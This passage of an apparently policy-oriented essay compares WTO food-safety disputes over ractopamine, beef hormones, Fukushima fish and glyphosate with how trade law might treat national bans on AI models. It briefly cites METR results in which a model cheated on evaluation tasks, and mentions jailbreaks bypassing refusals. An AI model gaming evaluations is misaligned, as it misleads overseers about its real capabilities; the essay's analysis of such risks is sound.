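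The 2012 dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, followed the same pattern. JECFA had concluded that the proposed residues would not affect human health, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites advice from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which found too little data to propose any limit. This time the EU asked for the secret ballot, and members agreed by 92 votes to 41, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). They then voted 68 to 64 to proceed and adopted the limits by two votes. The American delegate, whose side won, thought voting should remain a rare exception.

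These votes decided which side would have the presumption in a later trade dispute, but they didn't change anyone's mind about the science. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out that the ractopamine limit made it easier for exporters to challenge countries that banned the drug. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2017) argues that Codex used to work like a club of senior food safety officials who sought consensus, and that its link to the WTO brought in trade disputes and majority votes.

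A majority vote is not obviously worse than requiring consensus, since somatotropin shows how long a standard can be held up. But AI negotiators should expect the same change. The eight points that the national institutes agreed on in San Diego are not binding, so the members could settle them without a dispute. If a model tested to those points gained a legal right of entry to foreign markets, governments would have a reason to argue over details such as token limits.

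### Hormones in beef, 1998

In April 1996, nine months after the Codex vote, the United States asked for a WTO panel on the EU's hormone ban, and Canada followed. A panel usually has three members, who hear the evidence and can consult scientists. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, but only on points of law.

The EU lost before the panel and argued on appeal that the panel should have deferred to the EU's scientific judgement. It distinguished de novo review, in which a panel is free to reach its own view of the facts, from deference, in which a panel checks whether the national authority followed the required procedure without redoing its investigation. The EU wanted the panel to apply a rule from the WTO's anti-dumping agreement, under which a panel must accept a national authority's unbiased and objective evaluation even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion.

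The Appellate Body rejected both approaches. Governments had put the deferential rule into one agreement and left it out of the other, so judges who added it would upset the balance between the powers that states had given up and those they had kept. Total deference would also not meet panels' duty to make an "objective assessment of the facts". But panels were badly placed to redo the scientific work themselves. This left a wide middle ground, which the Appellate Body narrowed by asking whether the ban was rationally related to a risk assessment.

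Most of the Appellate Body's answers favoured cautious governments. A government may rely on a risk assessment by another country or an international organisation. It may follow a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives are at stake. It doesn't have to show that the risk exceeds a minimum size. It may also consider what happens when farmers ignore the dosage rules, because the relevant risk is the one in the world "where people live and work and die".

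The EU still lost, because its evidence did not support its ban. Most of the studies it cited had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. The EU argued that farmers would misuse them but had not assessed that risk. It also cited reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, showing that these types of hormone could cause cancer. The Appellate Body found the reports relevant but too general, because they did not examine the residues left in meat.

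One scientist who advised the panel, George Lucier, estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that eating hormone-treated meat would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 people in an EU of 371 million. That total includes men, so about half that number would fit Lucier's estimate better. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat himself, not because it considered the risk too small.

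For the sixth hormone, MGA, Codex had no standard and the EU had almost no evidence. The United States and Canada refused to submit the assessments they knew of because the material was proprietary and confidential. The EU lost on MGA because it had no risk assessment. Article 5.7 covers cases where the evidence is insufficient, but the EU had chosen not to invoke it, and the Appellate Body held that a general principle of precaution could not replace the risk assessment. A rule that requires evidence favours whoever holds the evidence, which in AI is usually the developer and sometimes its government. If Britain had banned Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it would have been in much the same position as the EU with MGA.

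### Respectable science, 2008

The EU kept its ban. In 1999 the United States and Canada responded with import duties on EU goods worth $116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year. The EU also commissioned new research, and its advisers concluded that oestradiol, the most disputed of the hormones, could cause cancer and that no safe dose could be set. JECFA, however, set one in 1999, at up to 50 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight a day. In 2003 the EU made its ban on oestradiol permanent and its ban on the other five hormones provisional under Article 5.7. It then complained to the WTO about the continuing sanctions.

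The panel again found against the EU, relying heavily on the assessments of international bodies. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Its ruling, the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008), is usually known as *Continued Suspension*. It tells panels to take four steps:

1. Identify the science behind the measure.
2. Check that it comes from a qualified and respected source, even if most scientists disagree.
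3. Check that the reasoning built on it is objective and coherent.
4. Decide whether the results sufficiently support the measure.

A panel may consult scientists on each step, but may not ask them which side has the better science. *Administrative law tools and the mood of the Appellate Body decision*, a 2008 blog post on trade law, compares this to the US Supreme Court's view that judges reviewing an agency's facts should be guided by a "mood" rather than rigid rules.

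The panel had also chosen two advisers who had worked on JECFA's assessments of the same hormones. The Appellate Body ruled that this was unfair to the EU, because the advisers were asked to judge a challenge to their own work. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EU took this to mean that a country could contest an international standard without the people who wrote it advising the panel. That separation would be hard to arrange for AI, because there are few independent testers and they would probably help write any standard.

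METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much disagreement the 2008 test would allow. One country could count cheating as success and ban the model, while another could count cheating as failure and allow it. A panel would probably accept either figure as respectable science, because METR published both and explained its reasons. The exporter's best argument would come at the fourth step, because METR considered neither figure robust. If the ban survived that step, both countries could lawfully keep opposite findings about the same runs.

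A strict review would settle more disputes, but it would let three trade specialists overrule a health ministry on biology. A lenient review is risky because a government can nearly always find a qualified scientist who supports a ban it wants for other reasons. The 2008 test reduces this risk somewhat by requiring panels to examine the scientific reasoning as well as its source.

The case ended without a verdict on the ban because the Appellate Body lacked the factual findings to decide for itself and could not send the dispute back to a panel. In a 2009 settlement, the United States agreed to phase out its sanctions and the EU opened a quota for beef raised without hormones, but the two sides still disagreed about oestradiol.

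### Fish from Fukushima, 2019

After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, South Korea restricted Japanese food, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. It also required extra tests for other radioactive substances if a test found any caesium. Japan complained to the WTO in 2015 and won before a panel. According to Third World Network, the panel relied largely on outside experts' views about the food itself and gave less attention to continuing leaks from the plant.

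Korea had defined its level of protection in three parts. Radioactivity in food should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, be as low as reasonably achievable, and give consumers less than 1 millisievert a year. Japan proposed testing for caesium alone, with a limit of 100 becquerels per kilogram. One becquerel of caesium-137 gives an adult about 0.000013 millisieverts, so an adult who ate 60 kg of fish a year at that limit would receive about 0.08 millisieverts, less than a tenth of Korea's maximum.

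Japan had a strong case on the numerical limit alone. But in *Korea* (2019), the WTO Appellate Body found that the panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's definition and then, in effect, checked only the numerical limit. SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports* explains that the panel had also compared only the contamination in Japanese and other fish, without considering conditions in Japan that might contaminate food later. Brewster and Fischer describe Korea's victory as procedural in *Fishy SPS Measures?*.

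The Appellate Body again could not complete the analysis, so Korea kept its ban although nobody had established that it was justified. The two governments disagreed about what the ruling established about the facts. According to FoodNavigator-Asia's *‘Meaningless restrictions’* (2019), Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, said that the ruling recognised Japanese food as safe, but the appeal had not discussed contamination levels.

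An AI law could easily set a threshold like Korea's, such as "less than a 1% success rate, and as low as reasonably achievable". A foreign test that measured a 0.1% success rate would show that a model met the first half, but it would provide little evidence on the second, which depends on what more the developer could have done.

### Glyphosate: two findings in one year

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The two bodies had different jobs and read different evidence, and their disagreement did not arise from a government vote.

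| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify things that can cause cancer at some level of exposure | Advise on renewing EU approval, including a safe daily dose |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Published studies and data in public documents | Also manufacturers' unpublished studies |
| Evidence in humans | Limited | Very limited |

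IARC and EFSA also interpreted some of the same animal data differently. In a 1983 study, male mice ate feed with no glyphosate or one of three increasing doses. Malignant kidney tumours appeared in 0 of 49, 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 2 of 50 mice. In a one-sided test for a trend across all four groups, the probability of a rise at least this strong by chance alone is about 3.7%. Comparing only the highest dose with the untreated mice gives about 25%. IARC relied on the trend. EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons, tumour rates in earlier untreated mice and consistency between studies. EFSA's caution is reasonable because researchers who check many types of tumour will find some trends by chance, but two malignant tumours of a rare kind still count as some evidence.

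IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause harm, while EFSA assesses risk, meaning how likely harm is at real exposures. This difference only partly explains their dispute, because EFSA rejected the hazard too. In May 2016, a joint FAO/WHO expert meeting found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. That is a clearer example of the difference, because it is compatible with IARC's finding. The mice on the highest dose ate about 4,800 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, nearly 10,000 times the 0.5 mg that EFSA considers safe for people.

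Capability tests on AI models resemble the high-dose experiments, since AISI and CAISI often run them with the safeguards off. The likely harm from a deployment is closer to the risk from the amounts people actually eat. A country that banned a homework assistant because its underlying model had completed AISI's simulated network attack would be repeating the EU's mistake with the IARC reports on hormones, by relying on evidence that is relevant but does not assess the product itself.

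However, the developer could not simply reply that the assistant refuses such requests. The 1998 ruling let governments assess misuse, and using a known jailbreak is equivalent to a farmer ignoring the dosage rules. The importing country would have to assess how easily pupils or criminals could get past the refusals, not merely point out that they might.

The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and again in 2023, the second time for ten years, while IARC kept its classification, and nobody had to overrule either finding. Before governments refer a disagreement about an AI model to a higher body, they should check whether their testers answered the same question.

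### Since the Appellate Body stopped

The Appellate Body lost its quorum on 11 December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The Biden administration continued to block them. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses the judges of departing from the text of the agreements and of reopening panels' findings of fact when they had authority only over law. The Appellate Body had set the rules on who may re-examine facts, and the dispute over that question therefore contributed to its collapse.

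WTO panels still hear cases, but a losing government can keep a ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Costa Rica did not appeal when it lost a dispute with Mexico over avocados in 2022, so that ruling took effect. Panama lost a dispute with Costa Rica over products including dairy, meat and pineapples, and blocked the ruling by appealing in early 2025.

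Some governments have found substitutes for the WTO's appeals court. Since 2020 a group that includes the EU, China, Canada and Brazil has agreed to send appeals to arbitrators, and Japan and Britain joined later. The United States has stayed out. Regional trade agreements contain similar rules. In December 2024 a panel under the USMCA, the North American trade agreement, found that Mexico had not based its restrictions on genetically modified maize on a proper risk assessment, and Mexico withdrew them two months later. The EU cited *Continued Suspension* in its arbitration against Britain over a ban on fishing for sandeels, so the court's reasoning is still in use, but only between governments that agree to have their disputes judged.

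### Trade rules for AI

The SPS Agreement does not apply to AI. AI built into a physical product falls under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A model that customers use over the internet is more likely to be a service, under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Like the SPS Agreement, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade includes a presumption in favor of rules that follow international standards, but it does not require a measure to be based on a risk assessment. The services agreement only requires WTO members to take international standards into account when judging whether a country's requirements are lawful.

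Writers on AI and trade have mostly worked with these two treaties. In 2019 Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that trade rules could help spread AI standards from ISO and IEC, because governments must normally use international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. The WTO's 2024 report on AI, *Trading with Intelligence*, warned that diverging national rules could fragment the market. Many recent trade agreements forbid governments to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of entering the market. Kristina Irion, a law scholar in Amsterdam, argued in 2022 that the exceptions in these agreements were too narrow for proper outside scrutiny of algorithms.

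A WTO panel might never examine the evidence in a dispute over a powerful AI model, because WTO treaties let a government act to protect its essential security interests. A panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each country judges them for itself. Governments rarely make security claims about beef hormones, whereas Washington used security powers to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. If the American view prevailed, a government that blocked a model on security grounds would not have to show that its science was respectable or its reasoning coherent.
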